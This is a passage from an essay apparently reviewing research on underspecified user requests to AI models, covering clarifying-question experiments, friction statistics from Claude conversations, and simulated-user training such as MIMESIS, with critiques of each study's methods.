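Satisfaction with the final result is weak evidence for a related reason. *Is That Clear?* split 180 participants into two equal groups, one of which answered two clarifying questions before seeing each response. In one scenario, somebody had to install a smart lock within a week, and the assistant asked whether the participant would rather install it alone or have someone else do it. The response always respected that preference, but it might miss the deadline.

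People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied. They spent less time checking the responses, wrote fewer follow-up requests, and accepted more responses unchanged, including those that broke a requirement. They were more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the task the assistant had asked about than in a part it hadn't.

Answering questions also led to responses that suited people's preferences better, so some of the extra acceptance may have been deserved. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of a better response. The requirements were also assigned, and people might be more careful about their own deadlines. Even so, people accepted answers that broke written requirements they had in front of them, so acceptance can't be good evidence about wishes that nobody wrote down.

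A better test would show different people different options. If their stated preferences vary with the options, the questions are partly creating the preferences they appear to measure. This influence isn't always bad, since people often ask for help because they want ideas, but a researcher can't treat every agreement as evidence that the person already had that preference.

### How often people say too little

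Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's Claude chatbot over two weeks in April and May 2026. To protect privacy, Anthropic ran the analysis with its own software and gave the Stanford researchers only grouped results. The conversations came from the ordinary chat website, so they exclude Anthropic's coding and office agents.

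A language model first judged whether each conversation contained friction, such as a misunderstanding, a wrong output or an unmet expectation. It found friction in 49.7% of them. It then described the main cause, and the software grouped the descriptions.

| Main cause of friction | Share of conversations with friction | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The user said too little | 18.8% | 9.3% |
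| The user said too little and the model misread the request | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| The model alone | 38.6% | 19.2% |
| The user was adversarial | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The last column, calculated by multiplication, shows that underspecified requests played a part in about 30% of all conversations, on this coding. Missing information didn't always do lasting harm. In 78.7% of conversations with friction, the user tried to fix the problem, often by supplying the missing information.

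The model also rated how specific each user's language was. The most common score was 2, meaning a general direction without precision, and the average was 2.74. The paper's main text describes the scale as 1 to 5, but the instructions to the model use 1 to 6. A low score doesn't necessarily mean the request lacked anything important, since "Tell me a joke" is vague but adequate.

The labels are rough. For each measure, the researchers labelled 10 conversations from a public collection and compared their labels with a language model's. The labels agreed 56% of the time at first, and the researchers then rewrote the instructions until the model's labels matched theirs on all 10. They don't report a check on new conversations, and privacy rules prevented one on the Claude data. The instructions also gave "underspecified prompt" as an example of a cause, which may have made the model more likely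 to choose it. I trust the finding that people often say too little, but not the exact percentages.

The 30% figure may understate how many requests are incomplete, because it leaves out those where the model guessed the missing details correctly and those where nobody noticed the problem. The cook's conversation might well count as frictionless, since every answer to his four questions was correct and he didn't complain.

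Researchers can learn even less from logs about why information was missing. One of the study's scales gives its top score to a user who "slowly reveals or adds new requirements" over many turns. That user may have forgotten to mention a budget, discovered what she liked from the drafts, or changed her mind. She would need a different kind of help in each case, but the transcripts could be identical.

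*ThoughtTrace* (2026) gets closer by asking users to report their reasons for sending a message and their reactions to the reply. About 28% of the reactions expressed partial satisfaction or a complaint, for example that the content was irrelevant. These reports contain information that a transcript leaves out, though people asked for a reason may make one up on the spot.

### Richer simulated users

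Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, used these reports to train a simulated user that is harder to deal with. They identified 13 habits of real users, including judging replies by unstated criteria, adding demands as the work goes on, and not cooperating with clarifying questions.

The simulated user practised these habits in customer-service conversations with a support agent that stayed the same throughout. The simulated user was rewarded for showing the chosen habit naturally and at a suitable moment, while staying consistent with the facts of the case. It lost marks for describing the habit instead of acting it out.

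Phan and colleagues then trained one agent with this simulated user and another with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user. When tested with nine other simulated users across eight kinds of task, the agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. Coaching based on the simulated user's private reasoning raised its average to 31.1. Because the researchers swapped the whole simulated user, the comparison doesn't show how much the hidden criteria and shifting demands contributed. The agents also never worked with people.

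In principle, more detailed labels can teach an assistant to ask better questions. If the cook's label said that he wanted to know when to take the sausages off the heat, the assistant could earn a reward for asking about timing. DiscoverLLM goes further by recording which intentions a person could recognise but not yet state.

But somebody still has to write down what the simulated user hides. MIMESIS can only withhold information that is in the scenario, and DiscoverLLM's user can only discover what is in the tree. If the cook also wanted the sausages ready when his guests arrived, and the richer label left this out, a question about the guests would again go unrewarded. A more detailed label covers more of the user's purposes, but it will always leave some out.

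This may matter less if practising on thousands of hidden purposes teaches an assistant to notice when to look for one that nobody recorded. That possibility is the best argument for richer labels, but neither project tested it directly. Researchers would have to test the assistant with people who had unstated purposes of their own, and find out those purposes without relying on the assistant's questions.

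### Where a label is enough

Many requests don't have these problems. Somebody who asks for a document in another format usually wants exactly that, and a program can check that the new file opens and that its text is intact. A refund has to reach the right card, and a lock has to be installed by Friday. The user knows such requirements before the conversation starts, and they are unlikely to change during it. For these tasks, a label covers nearly everything that matters, and an assistant that asks about deeper motives wastes people's time.

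The Claude conversations suggest that this kind of work is common enough to matter. Shao and colleagues found that the assistant worked with little or no human input in 53.3% of conversations about converting document formats, compared with 4.9% of those about personal medical guidance. These figures measure how much control people kept, not whether they got what they wanted, but they are consistent with some requests needing little discussion.

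A label can also be adequate for part of a task. A traveller may have fixed dates and a fixed budget but no idea what she wants to do in the afternoons. A benchmark could check the dates and budget against a label and let the traveller judge the afternoon plans.

It isn't always clear from a request which kind it is. "Are the sausages brown yet?" looks as checkable as a question about a refund, but the man asked it four times while cooking, so he probably needed something besides the colour. An assistant could learn to respond to that repetition only if its training scores the whole conversation, because each of the four answers was correct.
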